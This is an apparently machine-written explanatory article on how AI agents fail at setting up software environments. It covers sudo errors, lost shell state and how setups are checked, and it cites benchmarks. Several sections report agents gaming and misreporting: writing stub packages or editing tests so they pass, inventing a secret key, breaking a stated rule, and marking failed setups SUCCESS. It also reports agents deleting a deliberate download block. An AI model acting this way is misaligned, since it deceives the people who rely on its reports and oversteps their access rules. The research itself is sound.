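A failed `sudo` command leaves the machine unchanged, so a model that chose the command once in that state might choose it again.

The closest experiment on this is in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), where OpenAI's o1 chose which parts a robot arm should move to open a "lockbox". This mechanical puzzle has four movable parts, some of which block others in ways that the model has to discover. o1 had at most 20 moves and received either camera images, images with depth information, or an exact written description of every part's position. It solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials with each kind of input, but the successful trials took up to 11 moves with plain images and up to 15 with the exact description.

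The images led o1 to misjudge the results of its moves more often, so Zenkri and Brock suspected that the errors themselves helped. They tested this with GPT-4o in a simulated lockbox, where they misreported the outcome of a move with a set probability. The model succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all reports were accurate. Its success rate was 2.85 times as high when 40% of the reports were wrong, but fell again at higher error rates.

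Loops, by contrast, became less common with noise. About 80% of the trials with accurate reports contained a loop, defined here as a sequence of at least three moves that occurs twice. At 40% noise, this share was about 26% lower. As a possible explanation, Zenkri and Brock suggest that after a failed move the model receives the same state as before, with nothing new to prompt a different choice, and that a false report breaks the pattern.

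The link between loops and success is weaker than it looks. A successful trial ends early, which leaves less time for a sequence to recur, so success could reduce loops as well as the other way round. With only four parts to choose from, even random moves would often repeat some sequence of three within 20 moves.

The puzzle is also a poor model of a terminal. When a part won't move, the agent isn't told why, whereas a terminal usually returns an error message, and an agent in a terminal has far more than four commands to choose from. The model's input also changes after a failure, because the history now includes the failed attempt. More randomness doesn't reliably prevent loops either. Chen and colleagues normally had Qwen3-8B choose its most likely next words, and when they let it choose more randomly, its loop rate on CodeGym rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. The lockbox result is a reason to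 test whether an unchanged state causes loops in terminals, but it doesn't show that it does.

### Three ways for `sudo` to fail

An agent can misinterpret an error message. For example, `sudo` can fail for at least three reasons that call for different responses.

| Cause | Typical message | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| `sudo` is not installed | `sudo: command not found` | Check whether the agent is already root, and if so drop the prefix |
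| `sudo` wants a password, but there is no terminal to type it into | `sudo: a terminal is required to read the password` | Ask the user to run the command or to grant access |
| The user has no permission to use `sudo` | `user is not in the sudoers file` | Stop and report what the restriction blocks |

If `sudo` is missing, the agent can run `id -u` to check whether it is root. The command prints 0 for root, which can run `apt install` directly. Any other number means the agent is an ordinary user, so rewording the install command won't let it install a system package. It may still be able to install what it needs in its home directory, for example with `nvm` or a Python virtual environment.

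If the harness gives the agent an interactive terminal, `sudo` waits for someone to type a password, and the agent may mistake the wait for a slow installation. With the option `-n`, `sudo` fails immediately instead of asking. The error shows that a person is needed, and the agent should not guess the password or search the disk for one.

The sudoers file lists who may use `sudo` and for which commands. If the agent's account isn't listed, an administrator may well have decided not to give the agent root permissions, so the agent should not look for another way to get them. It can finish the parts of the setup that don't need root, then report the command it could not run, the error, and what the project still lacks.

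The exit code only partly shows why a `sudo` command failed. The shell returns 127 when `sudo` is missing, but `sudo` itself normally returns 1 both when it cannot get a password and when the user lacks permission. The agent has to read the error message to tell those two apart.

In the nginx task, the plain model apparently recognized from the message that `sudo` was missing, but not that any command starting with it would therefore fail.

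### Familiar tasks in altered environments

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how often agents stop halfway like this. Their study, from September 2026, takes ordinary terminal tasks and changes something that a successful solution relied on. They built the altered tasks with GPT-5.5, in these steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times and has to succeed at least once.
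2. GPT-5.5 then lists what the attempts took for granted, for example that a certain directory is writable.
3. It changes the environment so that one of these assumptions is false. The task's instructions and its success criterion stay the same, and nothing tells the agent about the change.
4. The altered task enters the collection only if the original solution now fails, an adapted one passes, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight new attempts.

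This produced 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three benchmarks. Seven models attempted every task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first benchmark, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third.

Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label each step of the altered runs on the first benchmark. It counted a step as a retry if the agent repeated a failed approach, or changed it only superficially and kept the same false assumption.

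| Model | Original tasks solved (%) | Altered tasks solved (%) | Altered runs with a retry (%) | Retries followed by another retry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 9.8 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 50 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 17.4 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 40 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 45 |
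| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 35 |

All seven models sometimes retried a failed approach. The three that did best on the altered tasks rarely did so twice in a row, while the other four followed a retry with another 35% to 50% of the time. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini, nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the original tasks, so general weakness at terminal work can't explain its repeated retries.

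The main difficulty came after the models noticed a problem. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully changed its approach in 77.5%, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3% and 47.1%. When the instructions described what had changed, the models could usually do the task, regaining 71.7% of their lost performance on average.

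In two runs, GPT-5.4-mini had to start a server in the background, but the usual command for this, `nohup`, failed with "Operation not permitted". In one run, the agent read the log, saw that `nohup` was causing the failure and started the server without it. In the other, it kept trying commands that contained `nohup`, and the server never ran.

Another task was to repair `pip`, which could not search for packages because of a line added to its settings file. One run of GPT-OSS-120B found the line and removed it. Another got the error "No matching distribution found", blamed the Python version without checking, and declared the job finished. Its mistake was trusting a plausible guess more than misreading the message, which does not mention the settings file.

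Both successful agents got around an obstacle that is sometimes deliberate. A company may block package downloads for security reasons. An agent that deletes the blocking setting would then break a rule, although this test counts it as a success. Singh and colleagues suggest using similar environments to test whether agents respect access boundaries.

GPT-5.5 designed the altered tasks, labelled the runs and was also one of the seven models tested, so the results may be biased in its favour. Comparisons among the other six are more reliable. The labels show that persistent retrying is correlated with failure to find the cause, but they don't show whether either leads to the other.

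### A habit from installation guides

Installation guides for Ubuntu usually begin with `sudo apt update` or `sudo apt install` because they are written for someone logged in as an ordinary user. A model trained on thousands of these guides might add `sudo` automatically. But Dockerfiles usually run the same commands as root without `sudo`, so the training text contains both forms, and the model has to use the one that fits the machine.

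This explanation is a hypothesis, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues trace a repeated command to training text. Singh and colleagues describe an agent's assumptions as reflecting learned expectations of how environments usually behave, but they test what happens when an assumption fails, not where it came from. The circumstantial evidence is that all three variants of Qwen3-8B began the nginx task with the same `sudo` command, which could not work in the container.

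One could test directly whether the habit comes from installation guides by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without the guides that use `sudo`, and comparing their first commands in a container. It would be easier to tell an existing model that it is root and count how often it drops the prefix. This would show whether the information changes the model's default, but not whether the default came from the guides. Even if it did, habit would explain the first `sudo` better than the second, which came after an error message that named the missing program.

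## Why does a version switch disappear after the command that made it?

An agent may get no error when its switch to another language version is lost, unlike when it runs `sudo` on a machine that doesn't have it. The switching command returns exit code zero because it worked, but the next command runs on the old version.

### What a process inherits

Every running program on a Linux system is a process. When one process starts another, the new process gets a copy of its parent's environment variables and begins in its parent's current directory. The new process can change its own variables and directory, but these changes don't affect the parent and are lost when the new process ends.

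A shell is a process too, so it follows the same rule. The command `bash -c 'export MODE=test; echo $MODE'` starts a new shell, sets a variable there, prints "test" and returns zero. If the next command is `echo $MODE`, it also returns zero but prints an empty line, because the shell that had the variable no longer exists.

This is why `cd` and `export` are instructions to the shell itself. A separate program called `cd` could only change its own directory and then end, leaving the shell where it was. Version managers get around this by installing a shell function, a named piece of code that runs inside the current shell. `nvm use`, `pyenv shell` and `conda activate` all depend on such functions. (conda is a package manager, common in scientific Python, that keeps separate environments for separate projects.)

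The `source` command exists for the same reason. `source env.sh` runs the lines of a file in the current shell, so any variables they set remain available there. `bash env.sh` runs the same lines in a new process and leaves the current shell unchanged, but it still returns zero, so an agent that uses it by mistake gets no warning.

Files on disk remain after a process ends because they don't belong to it. So how long a change lasts depends mainly on whether the command wrote it to a file that later programs read.

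### One shell or a new one for every command

A harness can keep one shell open for the whole run or start a new one for each command. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers both. Its *Shell execution* recommends a new shell for each command in automated pipelines, and a persistent terminal for debugging and inspecting an environment.

mini-SWE-agent starts a new process each time. mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* gives three reasons:

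- In an open shell, it is hard to tell when a command has finished. The developers tried several methods, such as watching for the prompt to return, and found all of them unreliable.
- A bad command can kill the shell.
- Interrupting a command can leave the shell in a state that garbles later output.

The drawback of this design is that `cd` and `export` have no effect on the next command. According to the FAQ, the solution is to put them in front of every command that needs them, as in `cd /path/to/project && pytest`, and some models do this without being asked. According to mini-swe-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, the design also makes it trivial to run the commands in a container, because the developer only has to replace one function call.

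The harness's high scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes, are weak evidence for the FAQ's claim that none of this is a problem in practice. SWE-bench containers come with the project's dependencies already installed, which Arora and colleagues say is true of nearly all existing agent benchmarks. An agent that only edits code and runs tests has few settings to lose, so its score is a poor measure of how it handles setup work.

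In the prometheus run, which used mini-SWE-agent, the model kept changing Go's proxy and checksum settings between builds. If it set them by running `export` as a separate command, they were lost before the next build began. Settings saved to a file with `go env -w` would have lasted.

The AI company Anthropic uses both designs. Its coding agent Claude Code runs each command in a separate process but carries over only the working directory. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a new working directory applies to later commands if it is inside the project or another directory the user has added. Otherwise, the harness returns the agent to the project directory and notes this in the output. Variables don't carry over, and the page describes no similar notice for them, so an agent would usually learn of a lost variable from a later failure. Anthropic advises users to activate a conda environment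 before they start Claude Code, so that every command inherits it.

Anthropic's *Bash tool* specifies a command tool for developers who build their own agents. The developer's program instead keeps one Bash process running, so the directory and variables carry over from one command to the next. The sample code prints a unique line of text after each command so that the program can detect when the command has finished.

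A command that waits for input would otherwise block the shell forever, so the sample code sets a time limit, 30 seconds by default. When a command exceeds it, the program kills the shell and everything the command started, then opens a new shell without the old one's directory or variables. It tells the model only that the command timed out. An installation can easily take longer than 30 seconds, so with these defaults a slow download could undo an earlier version switch, and the output would not show that the two were related.

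OpenHands also keeps one session open. Its guide *Interactive Terminal* shows an agent starting Python in one step, running code in it in another, and then exiting. The harness returns output once the terminal has printed nothing for a set time, three seconds in the example.

Roman and Roman (2026) defend the persistent design in *Orchestral AI*, which describes their software for building agents. They argue that language models learned about terminals from text in which people type `cd` once and stay in the new directory, so a tool that behaves the same way should suit them. This is a plausible argument about design rather than a measured result. The mini-SWE-agent developers noticed that some models habitually prefix commands, which suggests that models can also adapt to the non-persistent design.

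Even a persistent shell keeps changes only within its own session. In Cloudflare's sandboxes for running code, a variable exported in one session is empty in another. If a harness builds a project in one session and tests it in another, a version switch in the build session doesn't affect the tests.

### Switching Python with pyenv

`pyenv` works by putting a directory of small stand-in programs, called shims, at the front of `PATH`. When someone types `python`, the shim of that name runs first, decides which version to use and passes the command to it. It makes this decision anew every time. According to the manual of pyenv, it uses the first of these that it finds:

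1. the environment variable `PYENV_VERSION`
2. a file called `.python-version` in the current directory
3. the nearest such file in the directories above it
4. the global version file in `pyenv`'s own directory

According to pyenv's *Simple Python version management*, `pyenv` uses the operating system's Python if there is no global file either.

Three commands set these sources, and their names don't make it obvious how long each one lasts.

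| Command | What it changes | Where it applies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pyenv shell 3.12.4` | Sets `PYENV_VERSION` | The current shell and programs started from it | Until the shell ends |
| `pyenv local 3.12.4` | Writes `.python-version` in the current directory | That directory and those below it | Until someone changes or deletes the file |
| `pyenv global 3.12.4` | Writes the global version file | Everywhere that nothing higher on the list applies | Until someone changes the file |

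The following trace is invented, but it follows these rules. The harness starts a new process for every command, always in the project directory. The shims are on `PATH`, the global version is 3.8.18, and Python 3.12.4 is also installed. Every command exits with status zero.

| Step | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `python --version` | Python 3.8.18 |
| 2 | `eval "$(pyenv init -)" && pyenv shell 3.12.4` | (none) |
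| 3 | `python --version` | Python 3.8.18 |
| 4 | `eval "$(pyenv init -)" && pyenv shell 3.12.4 && python --version` | Python 3.12.4 |
| 5 | `python --version` | Python 3.8.18 |
| 6 | `pyenv local 3.12.4` | (none) |
| 7 | `python --version` | Python 3.12.4 |

The `eval` in step 2 loads the shell function that `pyenv shell` needs. According to pyenv's instructions, `pyenv init -` installs this function, while `pyenv init --path` only enables the shims. Without the function, `pyenv shell` fails with an error about missing shell integration, so the agent can at least see that nothing has changed.

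Step 4 is the most misleading because the check ran in the same process as the switch. It confirms the switch in that process but doesn't show which version the next command will use. A careful agent that saw this output could reasonably go on to install the project's dependencies, and `pip` would put them into Python 3.8.

An agent that notices the old version at step 3 may run step 2 again. The harness would return the same empty output, and the exact-match rule would flag a loop. Rereading the output or retrying won't help, because the command is already correct. The agent can instead use a switch command that writes to a file, as in step 6. It can also avoid switching by putting `PYENV_VERSION=3.12.4` in front of the commands that need it, or by calling the new Python by its full path.

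The file that `pyenv local` writes affects only the directory where the agent ran the command and those below it. If the agent runs `cd backend && pyenv local 3.12.4` and its next command starts one level up, `python` is version 3.8.18 again. The command also adds a file to the project or changes an existing one, and somebody may later commit the change by accident.

A switch can also fail to take effect in a shell that stays open. If the project already contains a `.python-version` file that names 3.8.18, `pyenv global 3.12.4` returns zero and writes its file, but `python` in the project directory stays at 3.8.18 because the project's file takes precedence. According to pyenv's *COMMANDS.md*, `PYENV_VERSION` overrides the local file too. An agent that ran `pyenv shell 3.8.18` early in a long session, and has since lost that step to context compression, could run `pyenv local 3.12.4` and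 see no change because `PYENV_VERSION` is still set to 3.8.18.

The shims may also be missing from `PATH`. In Real Python's tutorial instructions, users add `pyenv`'s setup lines to a startup file, which a shell reads when it opens, and then restart the shell. If the agent's shell does not read that file, `pyenv global` still works as long as the agent can run `pyenv`, but the `python` command bypasses `pyenv`.

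`pyenv version` helps with most of these cases. According to the pyenv manual, it shows the current version and its origin, so the output includes the variable or file that set the version. It can't reveal missing shims, because it reports the version `pyenv` would choose, not the program the shell runs. To check for missing shims, the agent can run `command -v python`, which prints the path of the program the shell would start.

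### What lasts, and where

Other setup commands follow the same logic as the three forms of `pyenv`. The table below shows what happens to ten common changes at four boundaries, assuming the command worked.

The second column covers the next command in a harness such as mini-SWE-agent. These harnesses normally start a non-interactive shell, which runs a given command or script without waiting for someone to type, so the column also applies to a scheduled job in the same container. The third column covers a terminal that a person opens in that container as the same user. The fourth column shows whether later lines still have the change when the command is one line of a script that runs from top to bottom in a new container. The last column covers a command on its own `RUN` line in a Dockerfile.

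| Change | Next command in a new process | New interactive terminal | Later lines of a replayed script | Later steps of an image build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cd backend` | Lost | Lost | Lasts | Lost |
| `export MODE=test` | Lost | Lost | Lasts | Lost |
| `conda activate myenv` | Lost | Back to the default environment | Lasts, if the script loads conda's shell function first | Lost |
| `nvm use 20` | Lost | Back to nvm's default version | Lasts, if the script loads nvm first | Lost |
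| `pyenv shell 3.12.4` | Lost | Lost | Lasts, if the script loads pyenv's shell function first | Lost |
| `pyenv local 3.12.4` | Lasts in that directory | Lasts in that directory | Lasts in that directory | Lasts in that directory |
| `pyenv global 3.12.4` | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts |
| A line added to `.bashrc` | The file stays, but the shell doesn't read it | Takes effect | The file stays, but the script doesn't read it | The file stays, but the build doesn't read it |
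| `apt install -y curl` | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts |
| Starting a database | Usually still running | Usually still running | Usually still running | Stopped, though its data files stay |

Claude Code is an exception to the first row because it would keep the effect of `cd`. The `pyenv local` and `pyenv global` entries assume that the shims are on `PATH` and that nothing higher on `pyenv`'s list applies. Rebuilding the image loses the effects of any command that isn't in the Dockerfile, including the `apt` installation.

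The `.bashrc` row is the most confusing, because the standard advice for making a setting permanent is to edit this file. Bash reads it when opening an interactive terminal, but not when running a script or a single command. The `bun` user on the Cursor forum had this kind of problem. A new terminal would probably have found `bun`, so a person watching would struggle to see why the agent couldn't.

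Running `source ~/.bashrc` often doesn't solve this problem. Ubuntu's default `.bashrc` begins with a check that stops reading the file if the shell is not interactive. Installers usually add their lines at the end, so a non-interactive shell never reaches them, and `source` reports no error.

A version switch can also disappear during a Docker image build, because Docker runs each `RUN` line in a new shell. By default that shell is `sh`, not Bash. On Ubuntu, `sh` has no `source` command, so a line such as `RUN source ~/.nvm/nvm.sh` fails even if it worked in the agent's session. For settings that should last, Dockerfiles have `WORKDIR`, which sets the directory, and `ENV`, which sets a variable. Both apply to later build steps and to containers started from the image.

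Unlike everything else in the table, a database is a running process that also writes files. An image stores files but no running processes. If an agent starts a database and fills it during a build, the data may stay in the image, but each new container has to start the database again.

### Replaying a session as a script

Many setup systems have to turn an agent's session into something other people can run. EnvBench's Bash Agent does this by keeping only the commands that returned exit code zero. This excludes failed attempts from the setup script, but it can also lose changes that took effect, because an exit code covers the whole command and a command can change the machine before it fails.

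In this invented session, a Python project needs `libpq-dev`, a system package for working with the PostgreSQL database. Its requirements file also specifies a library version that is no longer available.

| Step | Command | What happens | Exit code | In the script? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `apt install -y libpq-dev && pip install -r requirements.txt` | `apt` succeeds, then `pip` can't find the old version | 1 | No |
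| 2 | `sed -i 's/oldlib==1.0/oldlib==1.1/' requirements.txt` | Corrects the version number | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | `pip install -r requirements.txt` | Installs everything | 0 | Yes |

The project now works in the agent's container. In a new container, the script runs steps 2 and 3 without `libpq-dev`, and `pip` fails to compile the database library. The script would have been complete if the agent had run `apt` and `pip` as separate commands. Harnesses that start a new process for every command make this failure more likely, because agents have to chain commands with `&&` to keep their settings.

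The filter also keeps some commands that failed. For example, `pip install -r requirements.txt | tail -n 5` normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which only shortens the output, so the code is zero even when the installation fails. Mistaken commands also stay in the script if they raised no error. The installation of Node.js 17 in the DataHub run, for instance, would have passed the filter.

A complete list of commands can still behave differently when it runs as one script. Suppose the agent ran each command in its own process, and two of them began with `cd backend &&`. In the script, the first `cd` stays in effect, so the second tries to enter `backend/backend` and fails.

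If the commands shared one shell, the opposite problem can arise when a failed command has already changed the shell's state. For example, if the agent runs `cd backend && make` and `make` fails, the filter drops the whole command, although the shell is now in `backend`. The next command, `pip install .`, then installs from `backend` in the session but from its parent directory in the script.

Restarting the shell can cut a script short. Installation guides, such as the one on Real Python, often end with `exec "$SHELL"`, which replaces the current shell with a new one that has read the startup file. If an agent runs this as a separate command and no input is waiting, the new shell exits immediately and returns zero, so the command passes the filter. In the script, it replaces the process that was reading the remaining lines, so they never run, though the script may still return zero.

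The EnvBench results give a rough upper limit on how often replay fails. For projects that use the Java build tool Maven, Eliseeva and colleagues could count build errors only where the setup script finished with exit code zero. With GPT-4o, the Bash Agent's scripts did so on 216 of the 268 Maven projects. On the other 52, about a fifth, the script presumably stopped with an error, even though each of its commands had succeeded in the agent's session. Some of those runs may have had other problems, such as producing no usable script. The Bash Agent still did far better than GPT-4o did when it wrote each script in a single request, since those scripts finished with exit code zero on only 30 projects.

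One way to avoid the problem is to have the agent write and repair a script. In HerAgent, as Li and colleagues described it in February 2026, the agent writes a complete Bash file, then runs it. After an error, it works out a repair, merges it into the file, and runs the file again. The file's template also makes Bash stop at the first failing command, so an error in the middle can't go unnoticed. Every success the agent has seen came from running the file, so there is no separate session to reconstruct afterwards. The drawback is that each repair requires another run of the script.

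Another solution keeps the step-by-step session but undoes the effects of failed commands. Chen and colleagues note in their paper on EnvPilot that Repo2Run, a setup agent for Python projects, includes a rollback feature. In the invented session above, returning the container to its state before step 1 would have removed `libpq-dev`. The agent would then have encountered the missing package again at step 3 and could have installed it with a command that was saved in the final record.

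### Handing the environment to a person

An agent can pass on an environment as a script, but often a developer opens a terminal on the machine where the agent has been working. Arora and colleagues reported lost changes for OpenHands in July 2025, and such losses can disrupt this kind of handover. They name two other systematic failures on SetupBench, incomplete installation of development tools and made-up task constraints.

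OpenHands lost changes even though it keeps its shell open. An open shell can hide the problem from the agent. Suppose an agent installs two versions of Node.js with `nvm`, switches to version 20, runs the project's tests and sees them pass. Every later command in that session also uses version 20, so the agent sees no sign that the switch is temporary. The developer's new terminal then opens with `nvm`'s default, which may be the other version. If every command had started a new process, the agent would have hit the problem itself at the next command.

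Persistent shells therefore make the agent's own work easier, but they let lost changes go unnoticed until someone else needs them. Checking from a new shell can reveal the loss sooner.

The agent can also make its choice last. For `nvm`, `nvm alias default 20` changes the version that new terminals use. Conda has no equally simple equivalent because the person normally has to activate the environment, so the agent should give the exact activation command when it reports that the work is finished. For a Python virtual environment, a directory that holds a project's own Python and libraries, the agent can give the full path to Python, such as `.venv/bin/python`, which works from any shell without activation.

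### The failed runs of EnvPilot

The most detailed published count of such failures comes from EnvPilot, the setup agent that reuses lessons from earlier runs. In a paper dated June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported three trials of it on 112 GitHub projects in nine programming languages, using DeepSeek-V3-0324. They took the best trial, in which it set up 87 projects, and read the logs of the 25 failures by hand. They give the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

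| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Toolchain and runtime | 15 (60%) | `uv` needed a newer Rust compiler than the agent used |
| Platform and system limits | 4 (16%) | The container would not let Chrome run in its normal protected mode |
| Native dependencies | 4 (16%) | `scikit-learn` failed on mismatched mathematical libraries |
| Wrong project type | 2 (8%) | The agent took the source code of PHP, written in C, for a Go project |

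Lost shell state belongs to the largest group of failures. Chen and colleagues put the Nuxt run in this group because the agent installed `pnpm` but never loaded the new `PATH`. They describe environment activation as a common issue, but the group also includes version conflicts, such as the one in `uv`, and they don't say how many of its 15 failures were of each kind. Activation failures could make up anywhere from a handful to more than half of all the failures.

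A wrong version and a missing activation can also be hard to tell apart in a log. If an agent installs the right compiler but the shell still finds the old one, the log shows the same outdated-version error as if the agent had never installed the new one. To tell which happened, someone has to check which versions were on the disk as well as which one the command found.

The agent doesn't always miss the activation step. In a case study on Nuxt from the same paper, EnvPilot installed `nvm`, selected the Node.js version the project needed, installed the dependencies with `pnpm` and got the tests to run. So the failure on Nuxt in the best trial doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked the necessary knowledge. The model had to run one extra command after an installation that had already reported success.

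## How can one tell whether an environment is finished?

In the failed Nuxt run, the agent installed `pnpm` without an error but then could not use it. Whether anyone notices this problem depends on what they check.

The table below lists seven checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. The example is an invented web application that needs a specific version of Python, a running PostgreSQL database, and a library for connecting to it.

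| Check | A fault that can get past it |
|---|---|
| The agent states that the setup is finished | Anything the agent overlooked or left out |
| The setup script ends with exit code zero | The script installed the wrong version of Python |
| Every import refers to an installed package or, in a compiled language, the code compiles | The library is installed but crashes when Python loads it |
| The test runner can load the tests | The database is not running |
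| The tests pass | The agent wrote a fake version of the library |
| A designated program runs and produces its output | Another part of the application lacks a package |
| The same program runs from a fresh shell or a rebuilt image | The same fault, because the program still doesn't use that part |

The last check changes where the program runs rather than what runs, so one can combine it with any of the others.

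### Exit codes and missing imports

The EnvBench results (Eliseeva et al., March 2025) show that an exit code is weak evidence that an environment is finished. GPT-4o's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the two columns is still instructive.

| Projects | Source of the setup script | Exit code zero | Set up correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 329 Python | Bash Agent with GPT-4o | 310 (94.2%) | 22 (6.7%) |
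| 665 Java and Kotlin | Bash Agent with GPT-4o | 547 (82.3%) | 196 (29.5%) |
| 665 Java and Kotlin | A fixed script, without a language model | 656 (98.6%) | 0 |

The fixed script, which runs the same steps for every project, had the best exit codes but set up no EnvBench project correctly. It scores zero by design, because the researchers left out all the projects it could set up, 62 in Python and 309 in Java and Kotlin. This also makes EnvBench harder than an ordinary sample of projects.

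A Java or Kotlin environment counts as correctly set up if the project's build tool can compile the project. A Python environment counts if the analysis program pyright finds no imports of missing packages anywhere in the project's code. Pyright examines the code without running it, so the check is practical for hundreds of projects.

The import check can be too strict. Two of the researchers, both professional Python developers, wrote setup scripts by hand for 30 randomly chosen projects. All 30 scripts ended with exit code zero, but only 20 (66.7%) passed the check. Some of the 10 projects that failed refer to obsolete packages, such as a Python 2 module in Python 3 code, and some choose their imports at run time, which pyright can't follow. On the project `biopsykit`, the expert's script and the Bash Agent's script with GPT-4o each left two missing imports, so both counted as failures.

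A perfect score was therefore unrealistic. With only 30 projects, the share that an expert could pass is plausibly anywhere from half to four fifths. But this limit explains only a small part of the agents' low scores. On the same 30 projects, the Bash Agent passed none with GPT-4o and three with GPT-4o-mini.

The import check can also be too lenient, because a package may be on the disk and still fail to load, for instance when a system library it needs is missing. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a comparison by the developers of SetupX, a setup agent from May 2026. They found that 90% of projects passed the static import check, but only 38% passed when they imported the packages inside the container.

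### Tests that start and tests that pass

Repo2Run uses a stronger check, `pytest --collect-only`, which loads a Python project's test files and lists their tests without running them. Loading a file executes its imports, so the check fails if a package crashes when imported. The check usually doesn't detect a database that isn't running, because the tests that need it never start.

One reason not to run a project's tests is that they can fail because of bugs in the project itself, so an agent that had to make them all pass might never finish, even if the environment was good. SetupX does run tests, and tries to distinguish these bugs from configuration problems. After the setup, one LLM agent, the Prosecutor, looks for configuration problems, and another, the Judge, runs its own checks to decide whether the evidence supports the problems the Prosecutor reports.

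Passing tests are better evidence than tests that merely load, as long as the agent hasn't changed what they test.

### Inventing a missing dependency

Matter's report, from Uppsala University in November 2026, examines what agents do when a correct setup is impossible. Matter built four small Python projects, each of which needs a package that the agent has no legitimate way to get:

- One package is on a private server, and the agent has no credentials for it.
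- Another is on a server that only computers inside a company network can reach.
- The third comes only from a vendor, for example after registration.
- The last is on a server whose security certificate the agent's system does not trust.

The tests need the package, so they can pass only if the agent writes a replacement or alters the tests. Matter calls either act fabrication and counts every run with passing tests as a case of it.

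In the first runs, Matter used Repo2Run with GPT-4o and SetupX with Qwen3.5 Plus, and also tried DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The agents first tried to install the package normally. When that failed, they wrote a stub, a stand-in that has the names the tests expect but doesn't do what the package does. Almost every run ended with a stub, and both harnesses counted most of these runs as successes.

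The same thing happened on a real project. Matter added a test to `nonebot2` that checks a message's signature against a secret key, but did not supply the key. SetupX looked for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned the invented key and changed the signature in the test to match. In three other real projects, Matter removed a part that was available from a public source, and SetupX restored it correctly.

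Forbidding fabrication only partly prevented it. With Qwen3.5 Plus in SetupX, all 16 runs without a rule fabricated the package. When the prompt included a rule to report a missing dependency rather than replace it, 15 of 24 runs still fabricated the package. When the same rule was in the project's `CONTRIBUTING.md` file, 21 of 24 did, and many agents never opened the file.

Some agents broke the rule right after mentioning it. In one run, the agent noted twice that it was not allowed to write a stub. It then reasoned that the company's own build process would normally supply the package, so creating it was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". It created the fake package in the same step.

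### What stopped the fabrication

Matter then built a simpler harness, MinimalSetupAgent, to test remedies one at a time. The agent can run shell commands and finish with an explanation. The table shows how many of 16 runs across two impossible projects ended with fabricated success.

| Addition to the harness | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
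| A written policy against cheating on tests | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with a rule against stand-in packages | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with that rule, and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop if a dependency is unobtainable, and never to replace it | 3 | 0 |
| The direct instruction and the tool, with the run ending when the agent files a report | 0 | 0 |

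Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only addition. The general policy mentions fake data but not fake packages, and naming the forbidden behaviour made a large difference for both models once they also had the tool. The task's wording mattered less. In a separate comparison, agents fabricated the package in all 24 runs of each version, whether the task was to make the tests pass or only to report whether they passed.

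With only the direct instruction not to fabricate, Qwen3.5-Plus stopped fabricating in 13 runs, but in all 13 it kept trying the impossible setup until the 60-step limit. When it could end the run by filing a report, it reported the problem in 15 of 16 runs. The remedies didn't make agents give up too easily. On a third project, where setup was possible, agents completed it in every run.

The best remedy needed changes to work in the two existing harnesses. In SetupX, fabrication fell from 15 of 16 runs to seven when the agent could file a report by writing a text command, and to none when every action, including the report, was a separate tool. In Repo2Run, the agent still fabricated the package in 13 of 16 runs even with separate tools. It stopped only after Matter replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which puts much more emphasis on passing the tests, and removed a reminder about the tests that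 followed every step. Matter made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one worked.

The difference between 16 out of 16 and zero out of 16 is too large to be chance. But the experiments with the remedies cover only two impossible projects and at most two models, so other agents may need different remedies.

### Running the paper's experiment

Another way to test an environment is to make it do the work it was built for. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) applies this idea to the software that researchers publish with their papers. Each of its 51 tasks gives an agent a paper, its code and a newly installed virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). When the agent has finished, a hidden program runs a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments and checks the output.

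One of the papers presents AdaLoRA, which adapts a language model by training relatively few parameters. The hidden program trains a model with this method for three steps on 64 examples, then checks for a file that the central part of the method should have written. The researchers' setup scripts passed the checks on all 51 tasks, so a perfect score is possible on these tasks, unlike on EnvBench.

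GPT-5.3-Codex failed the AdaLoRA task after running a test that looked reasonable. It installed the paper's library, wrote a small test with a toy model, saw the test pass and reported success. But the paper's experiment also needs the package `huggingface_hub`, which the toy model doesn't use and the agent had not installed.

Wang and colleagues ran five models in OpenHands, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. In 99 of the failed runs, a general scan of the output for crashes, missing packages and compilation errors found nothing wrong, and only the check written for the specific paper revealed the failure.

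The agents also had to leave a file that gave the setup's status as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. The table covers the runs that the agent ended itself, before reaching the time or step limit.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 51 | Runs the agent ended itself | Of these, passed | Of these, failed with status SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
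| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 28 | 13 | 15 |
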